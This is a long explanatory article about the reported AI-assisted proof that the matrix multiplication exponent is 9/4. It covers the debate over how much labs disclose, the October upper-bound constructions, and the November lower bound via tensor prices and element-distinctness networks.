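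On 29 September, a week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence published guidelines for this kind of work. The group is made up of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and independent of the AI companies. It asked laboratories to name the model behind a result and to publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, and the time and cost. OpenAI supplied part of this information in October. The table compares that release with what is known about the November paper.

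| What the group asked for | October collection | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | none, only "internal frontier model" | none |
| Prompts | for ten proofs, according to Leech and colleagues | none known |
| Summary of the reasoning | for ten results | none known |
| Time and cost | one average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro | none known |

Leech and colleagues report finding prompts for the same ten proofs that have summaries. This is a little uncertain, because OpenAI's announcement lists the summaries, the estimate of computing and the number of problems tried, but does not mention prompts. Even if Leech and colleagues are right, more than 97% of the families came with neither a prompt nor a summary.

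Leech and colleagues also object to calling the ten summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. A full trace would show how a proof came about, including the dead ends and perhaps the moment when the model picked up an idea from an existing paper. A summary can leave these out and make the discovery look tidier than it was. In August, OpenAI had released a narration of the model's thinking for each of its ten solutions. In October, it published about as many accounts for a collection 37 times as large.

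Prompts also matter because they can contain a key idea, and credit for that idea belongs to whoever had it. Credit was already contentious after the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, when, Axios reported, questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the result. Axios also raised the wider question of whether researchers can trust the laboratories enough to use their tools on unpublished discoveries. Publishing the prompts would not entirely resolve these questions, because a model can also learn an idea during training.

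The group went further and asked laboratories to stop testing private models on hard mathematical problems. In a passage that Constantin quotes, it warned that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI did not agree to stop. In its October announcement, it wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice, but that it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. It also promised to keep updating its standards in response to feedback.

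OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a company can hardly improve a model for research without trying it on research. But the argument justifies testing in general more easily than testing on the most famous open problems. Once an internal model has settled the value of ω, no outside mathematician can be the first to do so, however soon the company releases the model. The November paper appeared eight weeks after the group's request, and the model that produced it was still private.

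The number theorist Andrew Sutherland has raised a more basic objection. Sutherland argues that claims that a single agent produced a result remain unverified until outsiders can repeat them. The objection concerns the procedure, not the theorems, which anyone can check without the model. The only evidence for the procedure is OpenAI's own account, and the company has an obvious interest in making its model look cheap to run and independent. OpenAI's answer is its promise to release the model behind the October collection.

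That release would allow a fairly good test of the October claims if OpenAI also published the prompts and the number of attempts. Outsiders could run the same prompts many times and count how often the model produced a proof. The lower bound would be harder to test because its proof has been public since 24 November, and a model that had trained on it or could find it online might only reproduce it. A fair repetition would need a version of the model and a stored copy of the internet from before that date.

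## The upper bound of 9/4, published in October

The upper bound is the easier half of the theorem to follow, because within five weeks of OpenAI's October release mathematicians had written several simpler proofs of it. All of them use the idea that multiplying polynomials takes few operations, and that a single multiplication of two polynomials can compute several small matrix products.

The model reached 9/4 in two steps, with *Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds* in September and *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent* eight days later. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) also cites a third, less well-known manuscript, *Staggered extraction for exact matrix multiplication over every field*, which has the same September date as the first. So the model apparently tried more than one approach before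 it reached 9/4.

### Why polynomials are cheap

The length of a polynomial here means its number of coefficients. Multiplying polynomials of lengths a and b term by term takes ab multiplications. But the product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, and its values at a + b − 1 different points determine all of them. So we can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the two values at each point, and interpolate to find the product's coefficients. Evaluating and interpolating use only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which don't count towards the rank. For two polynomials of length 100, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

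The tensor for polynomial multiplication has ab entries equal to 1 but a rank of only a + b − 1. Matrix multiplication has no comparable shortcut. The question is how much matrix multiplication one can pack into a polynomial product.

### Six products for the price of five

The smallest useful case uses a polynomial of length 2, A = a₀ + a₁z, and one of length 4, E = p + εq₀z + εq₁z² − rz³, where ε is a very small number. The product AE has five coefficients, so computing it takes five multiplications.

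| Power of z | Coefficient of AE |
|---|---|
| 1 | a₀p |
| z | a₁p + εa₀q₀ |
| z² | ε(a₁q₀ + a₀q₁) |
| z³ | −a₀r + εa₁q₁ |
| z⁴ | −a₁r |

Apart from errors of size ε, four of these coefficients are a₀p, a₁p, a₀r and a₁r, two of them with a minus sign. These are the entries of the column (a₀, a₁) times the row (p, r). Dividing the z² coefficient by ε gives exactly a₁q₀ + a₀q₁, which is the row (a₁, a₀) times the column (q₀, q₁). The schoolbook method needs six multiplications for these two matrix products, four for the first and two for the second.

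Dario Bini showed in 1980 that the errors can be removed by running such a scheme for several values of ε and interpolating, and that the extra computation does not change the exponent.

This is the smallest case of a lemma in OpenAI's October paper that packs three products into one. Both matrix products use the same a₀ and a₁, but an algorithm for large matrices needs products of unrelated inputs.

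### Adding up volumes

Large matrix products are built by repeating small ones, so the rank of many combined copies of a tensor matters more than the rank of one copy. The N-th power of a tensor is the table that results from nesting N copies inside one another, as Strassen's method does with blocks. For 2-by-2 matrix multiplication, the N-th power is the multiplication of matrices of side 2^N. If the N-th power has rank R, the effective rank per copy is the N-th root of R. The limit of this root as N grows is called the asymptotic rank, and for the 2-by-2 matrix product it equals 2^ω.

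The volume of a matrix product is its number of schoolbook multiplications, which is ℓmn for an ℓ-by-m matrix times an m-by-n matrix. By the separation principle in OpenAI's October paper, a group of matrix products that share one input gives the same upper bound on ω as a single matrix product with their combined volume, if both take the same number of multiplications. If the group has total volume V and takes r multiplications, then ω is at most 3 log r / log V. Strassen's scheme has V = 8 and r = 7, so the formula gives the familiar bound of 2.807.

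For the example above, V = 6 and r = 5. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) work out this case in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* and get a bound just below 2.695. Sharing an input makes the bound weaker: if the two products had been unrelated, a theorem that Schönhage proved in 1981 would have given about 2.52.

The principle is powerful even without polynomials. Doğan and colleagues apply it to a tensor that Strassen studied in the 1980s. For three numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, the scheme computes x₁(s + εy₁), x₂(s + εy₂), x₃(s + εy₃) and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)s. The first three results are x₁s, x₂s and x₃s with small errors. Adding them, subtracting the fourth and dividing by ε gives x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. Together, these results have a volume of 6 and take four multiplications, so ω < 2.3212. The scheme is about forty years old and would have beaten the record of summer 2026 by a wide margin if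 anyone had known that the volumes could be added.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey that used AI readings of 38 of the October result families, also picks out this part of the paper, calling it the "shared-leg entropy inequality", where a leg is one of the three directions of the tensor. But Strassen's tensor does best with three numbers and gets worse with more, and getting below 2.32 required polynomials.

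### Two more products than multiplications

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a proof that constructs the algorithm and needs little advanced theory. The proof generalises OpenAI's three-for-one lemma. Rafael Pass is a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, the Technion and Tel Aviv University.

Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A, of length a, by c + 1 different polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on, each of length b. Instead of doing this directly, multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, up to P_c − zP_{c+1}. Then multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, and add everything up. The terms in the middle cancel, and what remains is

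AP₁ − z^c·AP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, these two products occupy different powers of z, so one can read off AP₁. Subtracting the first result from AP₁ gives zAP₂, the second result then gives AP₃ in the same way, and so on. This yields c + 1 products from c multiplications, but each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving.

The extra gain comes from the gap between the two products, where at least b consecutive powers of z have coefficient zero once c is at least a + 2b − 1. Pass multiplies another polynomial Q, of length a + b − 1, by ε and adds one coefficient of εQ to each difference, in a position that the differences already occupy, so they don't get longer. In the sum, the b middle coefficients of AQ fall exactly into the gap, and dividing by ε recovers them. The other coefficients of AQ overlap with the two products, but they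 carry a factor of ε and count as small errors.

This gives c + 2 products from c multiplications. Of these products, c + 1 are complete and one consists only of middle coefficients. In the five-multiplication example, c was 1 and the shift was z³ instead of z. The numbers p and r were the two end products, and q₀ and q₁ filled the gap between them.

### Where 9/4 comes from

For polynomials of length 100, we can take c = 300. Then 300 multiplications with right-hand polynomials of length 101 give 302 products with A with target length 100. The right-hand polynomials are 1% longer, and the number of products is two thirds of a percent higher.

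This ratio determines the exponent. Here, the content of a polynomial product means the volume of matrix multiplication that fits into it, in the long run and averaged over the roles of the two inputs and the output. With that averaging, a middle product has the same content as a complete one. All 302 products share the input A, so their contents add up. Making the right-hand polynomial 1% longer must therefore raise the content by at least about two thirds of a percent. By symmetry, the same holds for the left-hand polynomial, so making both 1% longer raises the content by at least about four thirds of a percent. The content of a product of two polynomials of length L thus grows at least as fast as L^(4/3).

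It takes only 2L − 1 multiplications. An n-by-n matrix product has volume n³, and L^(4/3) equals n³ when L is n^(9/4). The number of multiplications is then about 2n^(9/4), and the factor of 2 does not affect the exponent.

Doğan and colleagues make this argument exact with two inequalities derived from identities in OpenAI's paper. The first is that the content is concave in the length b. Two products of length b can be turned into one of length b + 1 and one of length b − 1, so each further coefficient adds no more content than the one before. The second is that a product of lengths a and 4a − 1 has at least three times the content of a product of lengths a and a. Together they imply the growth rate of at least L^(4/3).

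### From the packing to an algorithm

The argument about content shows that a good method exists, and Pass's remaining steps build one. The construction starts by treating a product of two large matrices as a product of polynomials of length 1 with matrix coefficients. Each round makes the matrices smaller and the polynomials longer. Once the matrices have shrunk to a fixed size, interpolation completes the computation with few operations.

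Using the packing once gains only a factor of 1 + 2/c, too little to make up for the losses in later steps. Pass therefore uses polynomials in 2d variables and applies the packing in each variable separately. The gains multiply, so c^(2d) multiplications give (c + 2)^(2d) products. For half of the variables, it uses a mirror image of the packing, with c + 1 middle products and one complete product, obtained by exchanging the roles of the right-hand input and the output.

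The resulting products have different types, because each may be complete in some variables and partial in others. Recursion requires inputs and outputs of the same type, so Pass keeps only the products that are complete in exactly d variables. With c = 4 and two variables, it keeps 26 of 36. In general, it keeps at least one in d + 1, and this loss becomes negligible compared with the gain, which grows exponentially with d.

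The surviving products still share the left-hand input. To separate them, Pass introduces a new variable ξ and a polynomial A(ξ) that equals A₁ at ξ = 1, A₂ at ξ = 2, and so on. Pass then cuts each right-hand input into pieces and places the pieces that belong with A₁ at the points 1, 1 + ε, 1 + 2ε and so on. These points are distinct, so they can hold different pieces, but they are close enough that A(ξ) is nearly A₁ at all of them. Each value of ξ gives a single left-hand polynomial, so the packing applies. Interpolating over ξ then recovers the separate products, with an overhead of less than a factor of 2.

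So far this has reduced only the number of columns in the matrices. Pass combines it with two copies in which the inputs and the output exchange roles, one to reduce the number of rows and the other to reduce the dimension the two matrices share. A round consists of two such reductions, one that lengthens the right-hand polynomials and another that lengthens the left-hand ones.

In total, a round lets the algorithm handle matrices whose side is larger by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(4d). It increases the number of multiplications by a factor of at most 64 × (1 + 3/(c − 1))^(6d). For large d the 64 stops mattering, and the exponent is the ratio of the two logarithms:

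(6 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1))) / (4 × log(1 + 2/c)).

When c is large, the first logarithm is close to 3/c and the second to 2/c, so the ratio approaches 18/8, or 9/4. The table lists the ratio for several values of c.

| c | Limit of the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.564 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

The smallest c that gives an exponent below the laser method's 2.371177 is 10. For any exponent above 9/4, a finite number of variables and rounds produces a fixed scheme like Strassen's but vastly larger. Applying this scheme recursively gives the algorithm, which uses only integer arithmetic when the matrices contain integers.

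Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the field's usual joking term for methods that become useful only at impossibly large sizes. With the estimates in the proof, even a scheme that only matches the old record works on matrices whose side length has more than 8,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Pass also discloses substantial help from AI. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running Astra, helped him study OpenAI's paper, explore constructions and turn sketches into proofs. He also wrote most of the text with it through detailed prompts. Claude commented on the manuscript. Pass describes the main ideas as his own, but credits Codex with the trick of placing the pieces at 1, 1 + ε, 1 + 2ε, which came after he had suggested proving the step with ideas from error-correcting codes. Another AI system, Aristotle, produced a Lean version of about 3,600 lines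 in a single run, and Pass had not checked that code independently.

Three days before Pass, the Israeli computer scientist Amir Shpilka also gave an explicit algorithm, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). According to Doğan and colleagues, his construction likewise gets as close to 9/4 as one likes.

### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

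OpenAI's own proof uses the asymptotic spectrum and contains no algorithm. Strassen developed the theory of the asymptotic spectrum in the 1980s to decide when one computational task can replace another.

A tensor T converts into a tensor S if one can compute S by running T once, with only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers before and after. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) defines a weaker requirement, conversion at scale, in which one can obtain the N-th power of S from a power of T only slightly higher than N, for large N. Finding ω amounts to finding the smallest number of separate multiplications that can be converted, at scale, into a matrix product.

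Strassen's answer uses measures called spectral points. A spectral point assigns a non-negative number to every tensor and obeys four rules:

- A single multiplication has the value 1.
- Two independent tensors side by side have the sum of their values.
- Nesting one tensor inside another multiplies their values.
- A conversion never increases the value.

If T converts into S at scale, then every spectral point gives T at least as high a value as S. Strassen proved that the converse also holds. The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all spectral points, and 2^ω is the highest value that any of them gives to the 2-by-2 matrix product.

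Three easily described spectral points are the ranks of the ordinary matrices you get by flattening the table in each of its three directions. They give only the easy bound that ω is at least 2. But an upper bound on ω has to hold for every spectral point, including those nobody has described.

OpenAI's proof does this using only the rules. In their version of the proof, Amanov and colleagues take an arbitrary spectral point and write the value it gives the 2-by-2 matrix product as 2^p. The packing identities and the separation principle then give a lower limit on the value of polynomial multiplication. For two polynomials of length a, nesting all six versions of their product, with the inputs and output in different orders, gives a combined value of at least a^(8p/3). Interpolation gives an upper limit of (2a − 1)^6. Both limits can hold for large a only if 8p/3 is at most 6, so p is at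 most 9/4.

Since p was arbitrary, no spectral point can exceed 2^(9/4), and Strassen's theorem guarantees that suitable conversions exist. The theorem does not show how to construct them, so OpenAI could prove the bound in October without being able to write down a method that achieves it. This is also why the constructions by Pass and Shpilka were useful.

### Every field, and rectangular matrices

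OpenAI had stated the bound only for the complex numbers. The obstacle to extending it to other number systems was the separation principle, whose proof used a finite Fourier transform. This transform requires roots of unity, numbers that give 1 when raised to some positive whole-number power. The complex numbers contain n different n-th roots of unity for every n, but in arithmetic modulo 5 the only fifth root of unity is 1, and extending the number system adds no others.

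Houxi Lü removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication* (2026) by replacing the Fourier transform with ordinary polynomial multiplication and interpolation. The new step works in every characteristic. (The characteristic of a field is the number of times one must add 1 to itself to get 0, or zero if that never happens. Arithmetic modulo 5 has characteristic 5.)

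*Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds* (2026) uses a related version of the separation that shows why the field need not matter. Suppose several products share an input. Give each product a label h, and give each copy of the shared input a label g. To keep only the matching pairs, we want to multiply each term by ε^((g−h)²), which is 1 when the labels agree and almost 0 when they don't. But a factor attached to the shared input can depend only on g, and a factor attached to the rest only on h. Since (g − h)² equals 2g² + 2h² − (g + h)², and multiplying polynomials adds exponents, an auxiliary polynomial product can supply the part that depends on g + h. The labels are ordinary integers in the exponent of ε, whatever the field.

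Amanov and colleagues published their exposition on 22 October. Of those that these papers describe in full, it was the first to cover every field. Doğan and colleagues later published a version that avoids spectral points. It uses a modified form of the "value" of a tensor, which Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced for the laser method to measure how much matrix multiplication a tensor contains. The modified value lets the method borrow some matrix products and give them back, then averages over all six orders of the inputs and output. This is the precise form of what was called content above. Doğan and colleagues also wrote a Lean formalisation. Yuval Filmus, one of the mathematicians who had proved the limits on the laser method, independently found another proof that uses the classical tensor value.

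*Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Przemysław Uznański, 2026) extended the method to rectangular matrices, and Amanov and colleagues carried these bounds over to every field. The bounds imply that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes about as many operations as writing down the n² entries of the answer, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The laser method had achieved this only when the shorter side was at most n^0.321, and OpenAI's September paper had raised that limit to n^0.465.

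### Why the method stops at 9/4

By late October, several groups understood the method well. Amanov and colleagues proved that it could not be pushed further without a new idea.

They first listed everything the proof uses. Its five ingredients are the fact that the simplest polynomial products are also matrix products, the amount of computation interpolation requires, the separation principle, and the two packing identities behind concavity and tripling. The proof also uses the standard rules for combining conversions, such as doing one after another or exchanging the roles of inputs and output. They then constructed a function, F*, that behaves like a spectral point for everything on this list. None of the listed steps increases it. It gives r separate multiplications the value r and the n-by-n matrix product the value n^(9/4).

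Suppose a method combines the listed steps, in any order and number, to multiply n-by-n matrices with r multiplications. F* starts at r, never increases, and ends at n^(9/4), so r must be at least n^(9/4). The barrier also applies to bounds approached only in the limit.

No step on the list increases F*, but an unlisted conversion could, so the argument does not cover algorithms that use one. Amanov and colleagues state that a new conversion can help to get below 9/4 only if it violates one of the inequalities that F* satisfies.

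This possibility was worth taking seriously, because OpenAI's September paper had got past the limits on the laser method by using a different method. A more general barrier, called irreversibility, measures how much is lost by converting separate multiplications into a tensor and back. It barely limits the October argument, because polynomial multiplication is nearly reversible. One can make a product of two polynomials of length *a* from 2*a* − 1 separate multiplications and convert it back into *a* separate multiplications. As *a* grows, the resulting limit on ω falls towards 2.

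Turning the barrier into a lower bound for all algorithms would require showing that no conversion increases F*, or finding a true spectral point with the same value for matrix multiplication. Amanov and colleagues noted that ω would be exactly 9/4 if F* agreed with a spectral point on the relevant tensors, but they did not know whether it did. The November theorem implies that some spectral point takes the value 2^(9/4) on the 2-by-2 matrix product, but it does not imply that this point also matches F* on polynomial products.

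## The lower bound of 9/4, published in November

Showing that the October method cannot get below 9/4 left open whether a quite different algorithm could. The November paper rules this out by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, a task with no obvious connection to matrices. Shrinking the network repeatedly would make it smaller than a separate theorem allows.

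### Are all the words different?

Computer scientists call this task element distinctness. Zhou uses the November paper's version, in which the list has 2^w words of 2w bits each. For w = 2, the list has four words of four bits, or 16 input bits. About two thirds of those lists contain no repeat, and the share falls only to about 61% for longer lists, so always guessing the same answer would often be wrong.

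One could compare every pair of words, but sorting the list first is faster when it is long, because equal words then end up next to each other. A sorting network does this with a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each one looks at two positions and swaps the words if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons are enough for four words:

| Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1001, 0100, 1100, 0100 |
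| 1 and 2 | 0100, 1001, 1100, 0100 |
| 3 and 4 | 0100, 1001, 0100, 1100 |
| 1 and 3 | 0100, 1001, 0100, 1100 |
| 2 and 4 | 0100, 1001, 0100, 1100 |
| 2 and 3 | 0100, 0100, 1001, 1100 |

Comparing the three pairs of neighbours then shows that the first two words are equal. The total is eight comparisons, whereas checking every pair of the four words takes only six. For 1,024 words, however, checking every pair takes 523,776 comparisons, while sorting them with a standard network that Ken Batcher published in 1968 takes 24,063, and comparing neighbours takes another 1,023.

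The proof depends on how many elementary steps sorting takes per input bit. The best sorting networks known in theory sort 2^w words of 2w bits each with a number of comparisons proportional to w × 2^w. Each comparison takes a number of elementary steps proportional to w, so the total is proportional to w² × 2^w. Dividing by the 2w × 2^w input bits gives a number of steps per bit proportional to w.

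### A network of small tables

The proof needs this test in the form of a tensor network. Each node of the network holds a table of numbers, indexed by at most three bits. Two nodes joined by a wire share a bit, and the input bits enter on wires with one free end. For a given input, each choice of bits for the inner wires selects one entry from every node's table. The network's value is the sum, over all such choices, of the product of the selected entries. The network tests distinctness if this value is 1 for every list without a repeat and 0 for every other list.

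Any circuit of ordinary logic gates translates into such a network. A gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes a table that holds a 1 where c is the correct output and a 0 elsewhere. If the gate tests whether two bits differ, a second node can be attached to its output wire, with a 0 for c = 0 and a 1 for c = 1.

- For a = 1 and b = 0, the gate's table holds a 0 at c = 0 and a 1 at c = 1, so the total is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.
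- For a = 1 and b = 1, the two entries are the other way round, and the total is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

In a larger circuit, further tables copy a bit to every place that uses it. For each input, only one choice of inner values agrees with every gate, so the product for every other choice is 0. The network is not much bigger than the circuit. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, a project that checks proofs by computer, counts at most three nodes per gate, plus one per input bit, plus two more.

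Translating a network into a circuit can greatly increase its size, because many of the products in the network may be nonzero. A network with 40 inner wires adds up about a trillion products, but its size is only 40 wires. A lower bound for networks is therefore stronger than one for circuits, and outsiders soon used the November bound to derive a result about circuits.

### How small the network can be

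A network needs at least one wire for every input bit, so the number of nodes and wires per input bit cannot fall below a constant. Theorem 2.2 of the November paper proves that this number must grow with the word length w. For some fixed η > 0 and all sufficiently large w, it exceeds w^η.

This may be far below the cost of sorting. The theorem does not give a value for η, and Go Check Yourself found that the Lean proof establishes only that a suitable η exists. If η were 0.01, the guaranteed cost at w = 1,000,000 would be 1.15 per bit. A bound this small is still enough to prove the lower bound on ω, because the supposed algorithm would allow repeated savings that would eventually overcome any positive power of w.

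The limit must also hold when one network tests many lists together. Because the exponent ω describes behavior at scale, an algorithm that beats 9/4 may save nothing on a single small tensor and help only when many copies of that tensor are nested. Using such an algorithm for distinctness tests therefore requires many lists at once.

A limit for one list would not automatically cover this case, because computing things together can take less work. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by one vector takes about n² multiplications. Doing this separately for n vectors would take about n³, but doing it for all of them together is a matrix product, which takes roughly n^2.25. According to Maier, OpenAI's theorem holds even if the network reuses computations between lists, so the work per input bit still stays above a fixed power of the word length.

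### Price as distance

The saving from a faster algorithm comes from a geometric way of measuring tensors. The October proof used spectral points, which assign every tensor a value that no conversion can increase. Zhou calls the base-2 logarithm of this value the tensor's "price". Nesting tensors multiplies their values, which adds their prices.

The three directions of a tensor, A, B and C, can be represented as three points in a space, where the distance between two points is the value of a bit that those two directions share. These values satisfy the triangle inequality, as distances must. If A and B share one bit and B and C share another, requiring B's two bits to be equal leaves a single bit that A and C share. This is a conversion, so the value of a bit between A and C is at most the sum of the other two values.

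Matrix multiplication forms a triangle because each pair of the three matrices shares an index. An entry of A is in row i and column j, an entry of B is in row j and column k, and an entry of C is in row i and column k. So A and B share j, B and C share k, and A and C share i. For 2-by-2 matrices, each index is one bit, and the number assigned to the whole product is the perimeter of the triangle, p.

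A collection of r separate multiplications looks different. It consists of one label with r possible values that A, B and C all share. If h is the price of one bit shared by all three, the collection costs h × log₂ r. Now suppose that r multiplications are enough for a product of n-by-n matrices. Since conversions never increase the price,

h × log₂ r ≥ p × log₂ n, and therefore r ≥ n^(p/h).

Every consistent system of values therefore proves that ω is at least p/h. For a good lower bound, the value of a bit shared by all three points must be small compared with that of the perimeter.

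OpenAI's companion paper *Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors* uses ordinary flat space to assign values to tensors. 闻乐 (2026) explains in *AI首次自己造出数学新理论！OpenAI给张量「定价」，挑战六大课题*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that a bit shared by three points has a value of half the perimeter of their triangle, while three separate bits have a total value of the whole perimeter. The ratio is 2 for every triangle, so flat geometry proves only the already known bound for matrix multiplication.

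In flat space, the weight of a shared bit is proportional to the chance that a random straight line separates the points that share it. A line that cuts through a triangle crosses two of its sides, so three separate bits, one per side, have twice the total weight of one bit shared by all three corners. Each line also corresponds to a way of flattening the table into an ordinary matrix, with the points on one side of the line as rows and those on the other side as columns. The flat weights are therefore in effect averages over flattenings, which cannot give a lower bound above 2.

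The November paper gets beyond it with a tripod, a space made of three arms of length 1 that meet at a centre, with A, B and C at the tips. Distances are measured along the arms, so each pair is 2 apart and the perimeter is 6, as in a flat triangle with sides of length 2. But a bit shared by all three tips takes 8/3 instead of 3.

| Position of A, B and C | Three separate bits | One common bit | Lower bound on ω |
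|---|---|---|---|
| B and C together, A at distance 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat triangle, sides of length 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tripod, arms of length 1 | 6 | 8/3 | 9/4 |

The number 8/3 is the smallest value of h that the October inequalities allow when the perimeter p is 6. In the form that Zhou gives them, they imply that 9h is at least 4p for any three points. (This is the upper bound again, since it means that p/h is at most 9/4.) When p is 6, h must therefore be at least 24/9, or 8/3.

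The October papers prove that a common bit always costs at least four ninths of the perimeter, and the November paper proves that for some prices it costs exactly four ninths. If we divide all the prices on the tripod by 8/3, a common bit costs 1 and each side is 3/4, so the three sides of a 2-by-2 matrix product add up to 9/4.

These numbers are easy to write down for a triangle, but the system must also assign a value to every other tensor, including those that can't be drawn as points and wires. The hard part is doing this so that no conversion increases the value. The function F* that Amanov and colleagues constructed in October had the right value for matrix multiplication, but they had checked it only against the steps of one method.

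The proof by contradiction closes this gap. Strassen's duality theorem guarantees that some consistent price system gives exactly ω. In their survey of the theory, Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) call it "a vast generalization of linear programming duality", the classical theorem that matches the best solution of an optimisation problem with the best proof that nothing better exists. If no price system gave as much as 9/4, there would be an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4. Ruling out that algorithm therefore proves that a price system giving at least 9/4 exists. This is why Zhou can describe the paper as a construction of prices and Maier can describe it as a proof by contradiction.

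Zhou credits Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who helped set several earlier records for ω, with a November manuscript that uses the same geometry to prove that the October bounds for rectangular matrices are also exact. For an n-by-n^c matrix times an n^c-by-n matrix, with c between 1/2 and 1, the exponent is 2 + (2c − 1)²/(4c), which gives 2.083 at c = 3/4 and 2.25 for square matrices.

### How a faster algorithm would shrink the network

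A method that multiplies n-by-n matrices with r products can also replace a triangle of three labels in a tensor network with a single label. Each label in the triangle has n values and is shared by two points. The new label has r values and is shared by all three points.

On the tripod, the triangle takes 6 × log₂ n, and the single label takes 8/3 × log₂ r. With ω = 9/4, log₂ r is about 9/4 × log₂ n, so both take the same amount. If ω were 2.2, the single label would take 5.87 × log₂ n, which is 2.2% less than the triangle.

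A single exchange of this kind does not produce a contradiction, because getting below the limit for distinctness tests requires combined savings of a power of w. As a rough illustration, 31 rounds that each save 2.2% halve the amount of computation. If 31 rounds were possible for every doubling of w, they would cancel the entire factor of w in the amount of computation needed for sorting. This is why the assumed algorithm must beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. If the saving could shrink from round to round, the amount of computation might level off above the limit.

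Most of the paper is about turning the lower price into a smaller network. Maier lists three tools for this: sorting, table lookup and what the paper calls "sphere tensors".

Sorting becomes easier in a tensor network, because the network can run through all possible answers and keep the right one. In a construction Zhou describes, some inner wires carry a proposed sorted list, and others carry a tag for each word giving its place in that list. The tables check that every word equals the entry at its tagged place and that the entries strictly increase. If all the words are different, exactly one choice passes these checks, so the total is 1. If a word occurs twice, no strictly increasing list contains both copies, so the total is 0.

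For four words of four bits, the tags take 8 bits and the proposed list takes 16. The network sums nearly 17 million products, but these bits add only 24 to its count of shared bits. The check on the order is necessary because four different words can be arranged in 24 ways. Without it, all 24 would pass and the total would be 24, which is 0 modulo 2, the same answer as for a list with a repeat.

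Checking the order takes only a constant number of steps per input bit. The table lookup takes more, because it has to confirm that each word matches the entry its tag points to. Zhou cuts every word into two halves and does one lookup for each half, using the same tags for both.

A lookup can in turn use distinctness tests. Suppose we have a list of different tagged words and want to know whether it contains a particular entry. We test the list once as it is and once with the entry added. The first test gives 1, and the second gives 0 if the entry was already there and 1 if it was not, so the first result minus the second is 1 exactly when the list contains the entry. For n entries, n selector bits determine which of them to add, and the network sums over all 2^n selections.

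Zhou relates this trick to a section of OpenAI's paper where list tests verify the tags. If sorting leads to lookups and lookups lead back to distinctness tests, the output of one round has the right form for the next, which is probably why the compression can repeat.

The sphere tensors belong to the geometric part. Zhou's formula for prices in flat space averages over all directions, which correspond to the points of a sphere. A natural guess is that the sphere tensors are actual tables of numbers whose prices come close to this average, which would turn a statement about distances into one about networks.

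With these tools, an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would give a network that tests many lists using fewer than w^η nodes and wires per input bit. Theorem 2.2 rules out such a network, so the algorithm cannot exist.

### The seven papers of 24 November

The proof of Theorem 2.2 relies on other papers that OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI catalogues this release as result family 379. Zhou counts seven results in it and lists seven manuscripts with that date.

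| Manuscript | Apparent role in the proof of ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|
| *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths* | the main paper |
| *Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors* | supplies the prices in flat space |
| *Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy* | possibly part of the limit for distinctness |
| *Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent* | possibly part of the limit for distinctness |
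| *The logarithmic exponent of finite Fourier transforms* | none known |
| *The logarithmic exponent of integer multiplication on tapes* | none known |
| *An exponential bound for sunflowers* | none known |

Go Check Yourself reports that Theorem 2.2 cites two companion preprints, labeled oaG and oaP. The G almost certainly refers to the 86-page geometry paper, and the P could refer to either the paper on paths or the one on the permanent. Both of those are about lower bounds for arithmetic circuits, and Zhou explains that such results have to simultaneously control many ways of cutting a graph in two.

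The proof needs the geometry paper because flat prices, which otherwise give only ω ≥ 2, can be used to prove more about networks with many inputs. If we place the input bits at points in flat space and the inner nodes wherever they make the wires shortest, the total length of the wires is at least the price of the tensor that the network computes. A high price therefore requires many wires or long ones.

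The geometry paper contains a related result about stars, in which wires run from a central node to several points. Different choices of the table at the centre can produce every tensor of a given size on those points. The highest price of such a tensor equals the total length of the wires when the centre is placed to make that total as small as possible.

It is therefore likely that flat geometry helps to prove the limit for distinctness tests, and that the contradiction then carries the argument from flat space to the tripod. The manuscript's dependence on the companion papers may also be mostly presentational, because Go Check Yourself found that the Lean version proves Theorem 2.2 from its own material, without importing the other two papers.

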